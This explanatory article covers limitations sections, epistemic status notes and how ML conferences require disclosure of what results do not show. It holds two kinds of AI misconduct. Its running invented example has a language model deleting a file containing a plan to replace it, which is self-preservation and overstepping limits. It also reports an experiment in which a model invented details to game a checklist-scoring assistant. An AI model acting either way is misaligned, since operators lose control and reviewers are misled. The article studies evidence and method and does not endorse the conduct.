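# Limitations sections, epistemic status notes and other ways of stating what research results do not show

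## What does it mean to say what a result does not show?

Researchers who publish a result often add a statement of how far it reaches. Machine learning conferences ask authors for a limitations section, writers on some web forums open their posts with a note on how far to trust them, and AI safety researchers spell out conclusions that their experiments do not support. These conventions differ in form and audience, but they address the same problem. An experiment gives a result for one version of a system, one set of inputs and one way of scoring the outcome, while readers usually want a general conclusion, such as whether the system is safe to use. A scope statement is a passage in which authors state which conclusions the result supports and which it does not.

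### An invented example: 30 runs in 100

The following study is invented. Researchers want to know whether a language model, a program that generates text and can operate software, will ever act against the people who run it. They write a scenario in which the model works as an office assistant, reads an email about a plan to replace it, and can delete the file containing the plan. They run the scenario 100 times, and the model deletes the file in 30 of the runs.

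This result shows that the behaviour can occur in the scenario. It also gives an estimate of how often. A model's output varies from run to run, so a second batch of 100 would probably not contain exactly 30 deletions, and statisticians express that variation as an interval around the observed rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

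where n is the number of runs, p is the observed proportion and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For p = 0.3 and n = 100 it runs from 21.9% to 39.6%, or roughly 22% to 40%. The formula rests on the assumption that each run has the same chance of a deletion and that no run affects another. It allows for chance variation among runs of this scenario and for nothing else. With 3,000 deletions in 10,000 runs the interval would shrink to about 29% to 31%, and the researchers would know no more than before about any other situation.

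In particular, they would not know how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose a share s of real conversations closely resembles the scenario, and the model misbehaves at rate r in those conversations and at rate q in all others. The overall rate is then s × r + (1 − s) × q. The study estimates only r. If the model never misbehaves elsewhere, the overall rate is about 3 in 1,000 if one real conversation in a hundred resembles the scenario and about 3 in 10 million if one in a million does, and the 30 runs fit both cases equally well.

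Estimating the ordinary rate of misbehavior takes a different kind of study. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the opening parts of past conversations and estimates how often a new model would misbehave when continuing them. The estimate holds for the traffic the researchers sampled, but new tools, world events or seasonal habits can change the traffic. The paper also states that, although the method worked well across several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the results "should not be read as evidence of robustness" to sudden jumps in what a model has the means to do.

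A small test can also reassure people too much. If the model had deleted no files in 100 runs, the Wilson interval would still reach up to 3.7%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial yet reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate how the largest of those probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts could predict the appearance of several such behaviours at up to a thousand times the test's query volume.

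The invented study also doesn't show how other models behave, since the researchers tested only one, or why this model deleted the file. It may have done so because the email threatened to replace it, or because it had been instructed to finish its task no matter what. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to change one element at a time. If they removed the threat and the deletions stayed near 30 in 100, the threat would not be the explanation.

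Whether any of this counts against the study depends on the study's purpose. According to *Promises and Perils of Experimentation*, a paper about psychology, an experiment that tests a theory must be sound within its own setting but need not generalize to others. Generalizing matters when researchers want to document a phenomenon or advise policymakers. Thirty deletions are enough to answer someone who doubted that a model would ever delete the file, but they are of very little help to an office manager deciding whether to install the model.

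### How readers arrive at the broader claim

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, observe that few psychology papers identify the population to which their findings apply, and argue that this leaves readers to assume the broadest possible generalisation. They propose that every discussion section name and justify its target populations. FORRT's glossary entry of the same name adds that any condition not listed counts as irrelevant to whether the effect will recur. This rule turns the statement into a commitment that others can check. If the invented team listed the model version and the wording of the email but not the name of the company, they would be predicting that a different company name makes no difference.

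The grammar of scientific summaries also contributes. "Language models sabotage their operators" is a generic, a sentence about a whole kind of thing that doesn't mention the conditions under which it holds. Joseph Wilson (2020), in an article also titled *Constraints on generality*, argues that misusing generics in popular science writing can weaken public confidence in science when people discover how much a conclusion depended on its conditions.

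### Limitations, hedges, caveats, confidence and future work

Authors can restrict a claim with several kinds of sentence, but they often don't distinguish between them. Each sentence below could appear in the invented study.

| Kind of sentence | Example from the invented study |
|---|---|
| Limitation | We tested one model in one scenario, which we wrote ourselves. |
| Hedge | Language models may be willing to act against their operators. |
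| Caveat | Readers should not take 30% as the rate in everyday use. |
| Statement of confidence | We are fairly confident that other teams would see the behaviour if they reran our scenario. |
| Plan for future work | We intend to test other models. |

A limitation is a feature of a study's design, data or analysis that restricts what its results support. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition and separates limitations from research ethics, which concerns harm to the people who take part in a study, and from broader impacts, which concern what the findings may later do to society. The 30 researchers in the study, from machine learning and neighbouring fields, defined limitations differently. One described a limitation as anything that would "put an asterisk on our conclusion", and another described limitations as vulnerabilities that invite criticism. They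 also disagreed about whether authors should list things that nobody had tested. Some wanted them listed, while one objected that speculative warnings can become myths and discourage useful work.

Some limitations are deliberate choices to narrow a study, such as recruiting a single age group. In *Limited by our limitations*, an article for researchers in medical education, Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019) call these "delimitations". Testing one model may be such a choice, but it restricts the conclusion as much as it would if the researchers had lacked the money to test more. Ross and Bibler Zaidi also separate threats to internal validity, which make the result inaccurate for the study itself, from threats to external validity, which stop it from applying elsewhere. In the invented runs, the figure of 30 would be wrong if the scoring software mistook a moved file for a deleted one. Even with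 perfect scoring, the use of a single scenario would limit where the figure applies.

A limitation such as "we tested one model" describes the study, but it doesn't state the consequence, which is that the result does not show how other models behave. Authors often leave that consequence out. In biomedicine, *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* (Puhan, Akl and colleagues, 2012) reports a keyword search of 400 papers from leading medical journals. Of these, 17% contained a word for limitations, and none discussed how a limitation could affect the conclusion. When two reviewers read the abstracts and discussions of 300 other medical papers, they found acknowledged limitations in 73%. Puhan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the closer reading, though the selection of papers also differed. Any count of limitations therefore depends heavily on what the counter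 accepts as a limitation.

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "suggests", that weakens a claim without giving the reason. Puhan and colleagues note that hedging can set a suitable tone, but can also help an author express an opinion that the facts do not fully support. The hedge in the table is of the second kind. Nobody tested "language models" in general, but "may" allows the general claim to stand without indicating what was missing.

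A caveat is any sentence that warns the reader against taking a claim further than the evidence goes, whether or not it names a limitation. In *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) plan to count limitation statements in medical journals. They accept ten forms, from a headed section to a passage that urges caution without mentioning limitations. This is sensible for a broad survey, but it means that a paper can count as disclosing limitations when its readers learn only that they should be careful.

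Statements of confidence raise a different problem, because "confidence" has a technical meaning and an everyday one. The 95% in the Wilson interval describes how reliably the formula captures the true rate over many repeated studies, while "fairly confident" describes someone's judgement. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out rules for the United Nations panel on climate change that separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is a probability, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, which authors assign by weighing the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement. The guidance warns against reading these levels as probabilities or confusing them with statistical confidence.

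It also helps to ask whether the doubt is about a fact, a number or the whole model of the situation. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the three using a coin that someone has flipped and covered. One can be unsure whether it shows heads (a fact), whether the chance of heads is exactly one half (a number) or whether a trickster supplied a coin with two heads (the model). Evidence about the trickster is hard to express as a number. In the invented study, the interval of 22% to 40% covers doubt about a number. It does not cover doubt about whether deleting a file in a staged office is a fair measure of willingness to act against operators, which may be the larger doubt.

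Plans for future work are the statements most easily mistaken for limitations and written in their place. *LimGen* (Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra, 2024) checked 60 papers by hand and found that many presented their future prospects as limitations. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the contents of limitations sections at two large conferences on language processing, with separate labels for limitations and future work. Under this scheme, 90 of the papers from 2025 (1.4%) had limitations sections that contained no limitation. Some of these sections expressed a limitation only as a proposal for later research. Similarly, a reader of "We intend to test other models" has to infer that the authors tested only one.

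A few more terms describe how such statements go wrong. Boilerplate is a caveat so general that it could appear in almost any paper, such as "more research is needed". Overclaiming means stating more than the evidence supports, as in "this model deletes files 30% of the time". Underclaiming means stating less than the evidence supports, such as dismissing the 30 deletions as an artifact of the scenario with no bearing on the model. The term also covers overstating how broad a system's failures are, such as concluding from one model's poor score on one arithmetic test that language models cannot do arithmetic. Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. A developer who announced that its model "behaved responsibly in the large majority of tests" would be spinning the same 100 runs.

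### Three conventions and their readers

A limitations section is a separate part of a paper where the authors list the limitations they acknowledge. Many conferences pair it with a checklist of questions that authors must answer, usually with yes, no or not applicable. Both help reviewers judge whether the paper's claims match its evidence.

An epistemic status note is a line or short paragraph, usually at the top of a post, in which the writer explains how they arrived at their claims and how much to trust them. Writers use these notes on forums about careful reasoning and about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The notes help forum readers, who often have no peer review to rely on.

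Scope statements in AI safety papers help reviewers, but they matter most for journalists and policymakers, who may repeat a striking result or act on it without studying the methods.

### Writing, reading and reporting

A convention of this kind can change what authors write, what readers believe, or what others report, and each effect needs its own evidence. The effect on writing can be measured by comparing papers from before and after a conference introduces a rule. Thaeprasit and colleagues did this and found that limitations sections went from rare to nearly universal, but they studied only the text of those sections, so their data cannot show whether any reader drew a narrower conclusion. Testing that requires an experiment in which some people see a claim with its caveat and others see the claim alone. Measuring the effect on reporting requires checking whether the caveat still accompanies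 the claim in press releases and news stories. Much of the controlled evidence on readers and reporting comes from medicine and science communication, and it bears on AI research only by analogy.

Uncertainty stated at one stage of communication can be lost at the next. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence assessments behind it included statements of uncertainty, but the Butler Review, an official inquiry set up in 2004, concluded that the public version had omitted them or not made them clear enough. The review found no deliberate distortion, but it noted that the government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy, while the intelligence committee had aimed at a dispassionate assessment.

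## What do machine learning conferences require authors to disclose, and is candour penalised?

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference organisers strongly influence what authors disclose. Organisers started asking about reproducibility in 2019, and later added questions about effects on society and then about limitations. The question about limitations is awkward for authors because the reviewers who read the answer also recommend whether to accept the paper.

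### From impact statements to limitations sections

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest machine learning conferences and received over 9,400 full papers in 2020. In 2019 its organisers introduced a checklist on whether other researchers could reproduce an experiment. In 2020 they added a broader impact statement, a separate passage on the work's possible effects on society. An author could write that statement without describing the limits of the results. For example, a paper on face recognition could discuss surveillance without mentioning that the system fails in poor light.

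The separate statement lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explain that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs combined reproducibility, ethics, societal impact and limitations in one form, which included the question "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" They put the form in the paper template, hoping that authors would see the questions early. Authors could now discuss societal impact wherever it fitted in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

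Smith and colleagues, whose interviews with researchers led to REAL ML, wrote in 2022 that disclosing limitations was still uncommon in machine learning, even though the checklist had encouraged separate sections for them.

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of the field that deals with text and speech, also started with reproducibility. In 2020 they introduced their own checklist, which Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) later analysed in *Reproducibility in NLP*. The checklist's 19 items covered matters such as the number of parameters in a model and how authors split their data. None concerned limitations. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper, but they only had to indicate whether the paper contained the information, and did not have to include it.

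For the 2022 meeting of NAACL, the North American branch of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the program chairs and several colleagues wrote a broader form, the Responsible NLP Research checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that ACL conferences share, now uses the checklist and describes it as largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS form. The checklist's first question, A1, is about limitations.

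EMNLP, another large NLP conference, then made a separate Limitations section mandatory in 2022. ACL's main conference did the same in 2023, and ACL Rolling Review adopted the requirement. With a checklist alone, an author can answer that the paper doesn't discuss its limitations and still submit it. A mandatory section removes that option. ACL Rolling Review's checklist guidance still includes the older, looser rule that information about limitations could be part of the conclusion.

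Readers of published NLP papers rarely saw the completed checklists until EMNLP 2025, which released them for all accepted papers (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*).

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review now ask authors similar questions but enforce them differently. NeurIPS requires a completed checklist but not a separate limitations section. According to its 2026 checklist guide, it will desk reject any paper without the checklist, which means rejecting it before reviewers see it. Authors may answer "no" or "n/a", and neither answer is generally grounds for rejection. Reviewers do see the answers, however, and the organisers ask them to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. The final version of the checklist also appears with the published paper, which in 2021 was only a recommendation.

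NeurIPS has kept the flexibility it introduced in 2021. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they needed no section titled "broader impacts" but should still consider possible harms, and NeurIPS (2026) repeats this in its main-track handbook. The instructions to reviewers count a Limitations section as main content, which must fit within nine pages, and papers over the limit risk desk rejection. An author whose paper already fills nine pages therefore has to cut other material to discuss limitations at more length.

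On ACL Rolling Review's form, an author who answers "yes" must name the section that holds the information, and one who answers "no" must give a reason or supply what is missing. A single "no" is not grounds for rejection, but ACL Rolling Review desk rejects submissions that systematically leave out both section names and reasons. It also reserves the right to desk reject papers that violate its call for papers.

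NeurIPS asks for more than a list of limitations in its Evaluations & Datasets track, which takes papers on how to test AI systems and on the data for doing so. In the track's 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers to check for what amounts to a scope statement, in which authors explain which claims a dataset supports, under what assumptions those claims hold, and what limitations constrain them. A team that turned the invented office scenario into a public test would have to explain whether a high score means that a model would sabotage its operators, or only that it deletes a file in this one story.

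### What the NeurIPS limitations item asks

The item in the 2026 guide lists four things for authors to consider. They would apply as follows to the invented study, in which a model deleted a file in 30 of 100 runs.

1. Authors should point out strong assumptions and how well the results hold up if those assumptions fail. The interval of 22% to 40% depends on every run having the same chance of a deletion.
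2. They should reflect on how the assumptions might fail in practice and what would follow. If the developer had updated the model halfway through, the 100 runs would mix two models and the interval would describe neither.
3. They should reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they used only a few datasets or a few runs. The invented team used one model and one scenario.
4. They should consider what affects performance. NeurIPS gives the example of a speech-to-text system that cannot reliably caption online lectures because it fails on technical jargon. In the invented study, the wording of the email might matter in the same way.

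The request to consider what would follow is the most valuable part of the item, because authors often leave that out.

The current guide's wording is close to that of NeurIPS (2022), but it also defines the negative answers. "No" means that the paper has limitations but does not discuss them, and "NA" means that it has none. Elsewhere on the form, "NA" can mean that a question does not apply, so a hurried author might choose it here without noticing that it makes a claim hardly any experimental paper could support. "No" is the more honest answer, although it does not identify any of the limitations.

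The guide is also slightly inconsistent about whether authors must justify answering "no". It describes the written justification as optional, but accepts "no" provided that authors justify it properly. Its examples of good reasons are that error bars would have taken too much computing power and that the authors could not find a dataset's licence. It's hard to think of an equally good reason for leaving out a limitation the authors already know about.

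The limitations item on the NeurIPS checklist complements the one before it, which covers whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. NeurIPS says claims should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize", and the abstract and introduction should state any important assumptions and limitations. Authors may mention a larger goal as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not reach it.

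The two items cover different faults. Suppose the invented team wrote "Language models sabotage their operators" in the abstract and admitted on page nine that they had tested one model. They could truthfully answer "yes" on limitations, but they should answer "no" on claims, because the abstract generalises far beyond that model. The question about claims matters more for the many readers who read only the abstract.

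### The promise to reward honesty

The limitations item says that authors might fear reviewers will use complete honesty as grounds for rejection, but that a worse outcome might be for reviewers to discover limitations the paper does not mention. It adds that reviewers "will be specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". ACL Rolling Review uses the same words.

NeurIPS instructs reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. Beygelzimer and colleagues announced in 2021 that the reviewer guidance would favour this, and the instruction appears twice in the 2026 handbook, in the general advice and on the review form. Reviewers enter "yes" on the form if they think the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work, and should otherwise offer constructive suggestions. They don't give this a numerical score, as they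 do for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Honesty can still earn credit under quality, since the Evaluations & Datasets guidelines define quality partly by whether authors are careful and honest about the strengths and weaknesses of their work.

Under the promise, reviewers should not penalise honesty about a weakness, but they can still mark a paper down for the weakness itself. The same review form gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a borderline paper. A reviewer who reads "we tested one model in one scenario" may therefore lower the score because the evidence is thin, and still be following the instructions. To the author, this looks the same as a penalty for candour, because the disclosure may be what drew the reviewer's attention to the limitation.

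Whether authors gain from disclosure depends on what reviewers would have noticed anyway. Suppose that disclosing a weakness costs a paper an amount d in the reviewers' judgement. If the authors keep quiet, reviewers find the weakness with probability f, and a concealed weakness then costs h. Disclosure is the better choice for the authors when

d < f × h

If reviewers penalise a concealed weakness they find twice as heavily as a disclosed one, disclosure helps authors only when reviewers would find more than half of such weaknesses by themselves. The promise to authors is an attempt to reduce the penalty for disclosed weaknesses, and the warning about undisclosed limitations is a reminder that the penalty for concealed ones may be high.

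The value of f varies widely between limitations. Any reviewer of the invented study would notice that it used one model, so the authors lose nothing by mentioning it. But the authors may be the only people who know that their scoring software sometimes counted a moved file as deleted. Here f is close to zero, and unless d is also close to zero, the authors do better by not disclosing it. Authors therefore have the least incentive to disclose the limitations that readers are least able to find themselves. The researcher who told Smith and colleagues that limitations invite criticism had some reason to worry.

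### Peer review and acknowledged limitations in medicine

A direct test of the promise would compare reviewers' scores for two versions of a paper that differ only in whether they admit a weakness. The organisers would be well placed to run one, since the NeurIPS program chairs study the review process through randomised experiments, according to the handbook. None of the studies described here is such a test. They show what happens to limitations during peer review and how answers on a reproducibility checklist correlate with acceptance.

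The evidence on peer review comes from medicine. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* covers 446 reports of randomised trials published in 2015 in 27 BioMed Central journals and *BMJ Open*. The researchers compared the discussion section in each first submission with the published version. They used one program to count sentences that acknowledged a limitation and another to score hedging. The second used a list of 190 words and phrases weighted from 1 to 5, so that "may" counted for more than "largely".

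The average number of limitation sentences rose from 2.48 to 3.87 between submission and publication. Of the submitted manuscripts, 202 (45%) contained no limitation sentences, and 63 of those had at least one when published. Only eight manuscripts had limitation sentences at submission but none at publication. The software detected none in a third of the published reports.

Hedging scores hardly changed, but a count of hedges is a poor guide to how strongly a paper states its case. The two papers that the researchers examined closely suggest that reviewers do moderate claims. One, a report of a trial on heart attack patients, originally stated that a treatment "appears to be" effective. A reviewer objected that the evidence was of borderline significance, and the published version reports instead that the analysis did not demonstrate a significant difference between patients with different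 risk factors. The claim became more modest, yet the hedging score fell further than in any other paper in the sample, partly because the revision removed the hedge along with the claim it softened. In the paper whose score rose most, the revision changed "no evidence" to "no strong evidence" and added three paragraphs, mainly about limitations.

These results lend some support to the NeurIPS warning that reviewers may discover limitations that authors leave out. Reviewers and editors at these journals seemed to ask for limitations, especially when a manuscript had few or none. The study also cites a survey covering ten papers in *The Lancet*, whose authors often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out of the published article.

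But the study can't show whether candour makes rejection more likely, because it includes only manuscripts that the journals later published. If editors had rejected the most candid submissions, those papers would be missing from the data. The researchers propose comparing rejected manuscripts with accepted ones.

The finding may also transfer poorly to machine learning conferences. A medical journal can ask for a revised manuscript before it decides. NeurIPS lets authors reply to reviewers but not submit a revised paper during that period, so they can add a limitation raised by a reviewer only after acceptance. The journals in the study also used open peer review and had editorial teams of above-average quality. The researchers note that blind review, which NeurIPS uses, may lead to different results.

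### Checklist answers and acceptance in NLP

Magnusson and colleagues had data on rejected papers, which the medical study lacked. They obtained anonymous checklist answers for 13,655 submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluded withdrawn and desk-rejected submissions, and analysed the remaining 10,405.

Submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. When the researchers grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, a straight line accounted for about half of the variation in the groups' acceptance rates (r² = 0.53). The differences for single answers were small. On average across the items, submissions that answered "yes" had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate, and those that answered "no" had a rate 0.7 points below it.

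This pattern does not prove that openness is rewarded. A "yes" on the form usually meant that the authors had reported a detail such as how long their program took to run, and was seldom an admission of anything. Careful researchers probably report more details and also do better work, which would produce the same pattern even if reviewers ignored the form.

The "no" answers are closer to candour, since the author admits that something is missing. Papers with these answers were accepted slightly less often, for at least two possible reasons. Reviewers may have held the admission against the authors, or they may have noticed the missing information while reading the paper. Magnusson and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they observed only the answers and the outcomes.

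Submissions that answered "yes" to every item had lower acceptance rates than the trend predicted, which favours the explanation that reviewers judged the paper itself. The researchers suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking, and they conclude that reviewers were not scoring papers on the answers. If they are right, an honest "no" would do little to lower a paper's chances of acceptance beyond the effect of the missing information itself.

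The item on source code is consistent with this. Only 46% of submissions reported a link to their code. Reviewers at two of the conferences rated papers with a link 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a scale of 1 to 5, but across the four conferences acceptance rates were nearly the same with or without one. Openly admitting this shortcoming therefore had no visible effect on acceptance. However, more than half of submissions shared it, and admitting a less common weakness might hurt a paper's chances.

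Acceptance rates also vary with the type of research. Submissions that collected new data had an acceptance rate about 5 points lower than the others, and the rate was below average even when authors said they had described how they collected the data. The researchers suggest that reviewers value new models over new data. A simple comparison of acceptance rates would therefore make it look as if describing data collection hurt a paper's chances.

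Authors also fill in these forms themselves and err in their own favour. Magnusson and colleagues cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where 39% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers could confirm it for only 28%.

More recent data offer a weaker comparison. EMNLP 2025 released checklists only for accepted papers, which it divides between a main track and the less selective Findings track. Jinnath and Zhao report that 57.8% of answers were "yes" in the main track and 55.5% in Findings, a small difference in the same direction as before. The checklist included an item on limitations (A1), but without rejected papers the data cannot show whether disclosing limitations made rejection more likely. Outside researchers would face a similar obstacle at NeurIPS, where reviews of rejected papers become public only if their authors agree.

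### A language model as checklist assistant

Organisers have also tried to improve authors' checklist answers before reviewers see them. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a voluntary tool at NeurIPS 2024 that used OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to check these answers before submission. For each of the 15 questions, the model received the author's answer and justification, the official guidelines and the paper's text. It returned written feedback and a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor improvements or 0 for critical problems. Reviewers never saw the results, so authors could admit a gap to the tool without risk.

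Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, and 78 answered a survey afterwards. Over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and over 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist. These figures are probably too high, since respondents had volunteered for both the tool and the survey. Even so, they rated the assistant lower after using it than authors had expected beforehand. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

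NeurIPS (2024) reports that in 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper twice, they changed at least one justification. More than half of the changed justifications more than doubled in length, though longer justifications are not necessarily better. The trial had no comparison group, so some authors might have made the same changes without help as the deadline approached.

The researchers tested this last possibility by trying to deceive their own tool. A second model used the assistant's feedback to rewrite the justifications over three rounds, without changing the paper. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a hardware description and a placeholder address for nonexistent code, and the assistant accepted both. The organisers concluded that such a tool could help authors but would be a poor substitute for human review.

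The inaccuracy figure is for a 2024 model, and later models may make fewer mistakes. But authors would still have an incentive to deceive a better model if its verdict affected acceptance. Jinnath and Zhao describe a later tool, ConfReady (2025), that helps authors draft their checklist answers. It may save time, but the organisers introduced the checklists to make authors reflect on their work, and an author who accepts a drafted answer can skip that reflection.

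For NeurIPS 2026, the organisers planned a main-track experiment in which every reviewer may use an approved language model for some papers but not for others. The handbook warns reviewers that authors may have adjusted their text to get a favourable response from a model. Reviewers in the Evaluations & Datasets track may not use language models at all. They receive an automated report on whether a dataset's documentation contains the required fields, including one for the dataset's limitations, but must judge for themselves whether the authors have filled them in adequately.

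## What do authors write when a limitations section is mandatory?

EMNLP made a Limitations section mandatory in 2022 and ACL did in 2023, so authors had to write one even if they had nothing they wanted to admit. To study what they wrote, Thaeprasit and colleagues collected 16,067 papers that the two conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model for most of the reading because there were too many papers for people to read closely, so the findings about content depend on the model's accuracy.

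### How a language model sorted the sections

The team used qualitative coding, a social science technique in which a reader attaches a short label, called a code, to each passage of a text. A codebook lists and defines the codes. To draft one, the researchers had a model label 50 sections, then compared its labels with a classification of limitations in AI research from *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The first codebook had 18 codes for limitations and 7 for other things authors put in these sections, such as plans for future work or claims of good results.

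Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, split each section into sentences or clauses. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then coded each piece and could propose a new code if none fitted. The researchers reviewed these proposals after each of four rounds and decided whether to add a code, widen an existing definition or treat the proposal as a duplicate. The final codebook had 40 codes for limitations and 10 for other content.

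To check the model, the researchers coded 150 sections themselves, with two or three people working independently on each. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement they observed and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect from random coding. Alpha is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The researchers reached 0.644, so they disagreed about 36% as much as random coders would. When they counted the model as an extra coder, alpha was 0.647. The model therefore differed from the people about as much as they differed from one another.

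Agreement among the human coders (alpha) was 0.82 for future work and 0.64 for limits of scope, but only 0.34 for "methodological constraints", which are weaknesses built into the design of a method. Trends in that last code are therefore less reliable. The human check used the first codebook, so it offers little evidence of how well the model applied the codes that the researchers added later.

### Nearly every paper now has a section

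Before the mandate, fewer than 10% of papers had a separate Limitations section. The share rose to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and reached 100% at EMNLP 2025. The researchers' software found no such section in 136 of the 15,944 papers subject to the mandate. They checked these by hand and found that 41 had one, 50 discussed their limitations elsewhere, and 45 did not discuss them.

Disclosure probably increased by less than this jump, because Thaeprasit and colleagues looked only at separate limitations sections, and authors in 2020 could mention limitations in their conclusion instead.

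When journals recommend disclosing limitations but don't enforce it, authors may still leave them out, as some have in biomedicine. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles* reports that medical journals' shared manuscript requirements suggested in 1991 that authors discuss the limitations of their findings. Ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) read 300 medical papers published in 30 journals in 2007 and found that 81 (27%) acknowledged no limitation. Puhan and colleagues cited this study, which is reported in full in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*. *BAGELS*, a 2025 study of computer-generated limitations by Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, mistakenly credits the 27% to Puhan and colleagues.

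In 183 (84%) of the 219 medical papers that acknowledged at least one limitation, the authors did not temper their conclusions because of it. Only 16 of all 300 papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract. The equivalent figures for NLP can't be calculated from Thaeprasit and colleagues' data, because their model's input did not include the abstracts or conclusions.

Some papers include the required section without stating a limitation in it. The 90 papers mentioned earlier did this in 2025, while only 13 omitted the section.

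### More limitations in about the same space

After the mandate, the median section settled at 138 to 150 words. The average number of different limitation codes per section rose from 1.63 in 2020 to 2.89 in 2025 at ACL, and from 1.90 to 3.02 at EMNLP. Most of this increase had happened by 2023.

Authors therefore write fewer words about each kind of limitation. Dividing the average section length by the average number of codes gives about 96 words per kind for ACL authors in 2020 and about 60 in 2025. Those figures include words about future work, excuses and good results. Sixty words are enough to state that a study used one model, but leave little room to explain how other models might behave differently.

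The table gives the share of all 16,067 papers that mention selected kinds of limitation.

| Kind of limitation | What authors admit | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limitation | They left out certain languages, models, tasks or data | 62.9% |
| Methodological constraints | The method has weaknesses built into its design | 39.8% |
| High resource requirements | The method needs a lot of computing power or memory | 20.5% |
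| Generalization gap | The method fails, or may fail, on other kinds of data | 15.0% |
| Empirical underperformance | The method does worse than a rival, or barely better | 7.1% |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test questions in training | 1.8% |
| Reproducibility gap | Other researchers may be unable to repeat the work | 1.1% |

The most common admissions tend to harm a paper the least, since any reviewer can see which languages and models it covers. Data leakage is harder for an outsider to detect and can invalidate a result. It probably threatens far more than 1.8% of papers, because developers often do not publish their training data, so authors cannot check what a model was trained on. The figures are consistent with authors disclosing what reviewers would notice anyway, but they don't prove it. Thaeprasit and colleagues write that their findings capture "what is said rather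 than what is true", and some problems may be mentioned rarely because they are rare.

Mentions of limits of scope also changed the most over time, rising from about 30% of sections in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Mentions of methodological constraints peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply. Within the scope category, statements about which model sizes or families the authors had tested grew fastest, from only one section in 2020 to 17.5% of sections in 2025.

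Research groups outside large companies mentioned limits of scope more often than teams made up entirely of large-company employees (63.6% compared with 56.6%). Of the 40 limitation codes, this was the only one that showed a statistically significant difference between the two. The reason may be that large companies can afford to test more models, but the researchers did not examine the cause.

Different branches of NLP reported similar limitations. The researchers compared 1,160 combinations of 29 research areas and 40 codes, and only 32 differed significantly from the average for the field. Some of the exceptions are easy to understand, such as summarization papers mentioning their reliance on automatic scoring 3.3 times as often as expected.

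This uniformity could have causes other than authors copying stock phrases from one another. The researchers made 1,160 comparisons, so they had to apply a strict standard of significance, which would hide many moderate differences. The codes are also broad. Limits of scope include both "we tested only English", which could appear in hundreds of papers, and "we tested only discharge notes from one hospital", which could appear in very few. To measure boilerplate, researchers would have to judge how specific each statement is, as well as what it is about.

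### Why the data cannot isolate the effect of the mandate

Limits of scope overtook methodological constraints as the most common kind of limitation at almost exactly the time of EMNLP 2022, the first conference under the mandate. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against concluding that the mandate caused the change, because researchers were rapidly adopting large language models at around the same time.

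Either the mandate or the rise of large models could have produced the trend. Authors who must write something may choose a safe statement about what they did not test. But large models may also have changed the research itself. A team that designs a new method can describe its weaknesses, whereas a team that tests existing models can afford to run only some of them and will report that as a limit of scope. The mandate applied to every paper at a conference at once, so the data contain no comparable papers from the same conference that used large language models but were exempt.

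The growth in statements about model size suggests that large language models account for part of the trend. The share of sections that state which languages a study covered rose from zero in 2020 to 13.1% in 2022, then stayed near that level. The researchers think the rise reflects growing awareness that the field concentrates on English, but most of the 2022 sections came from EMNLP, so the mandate may also have contributed.

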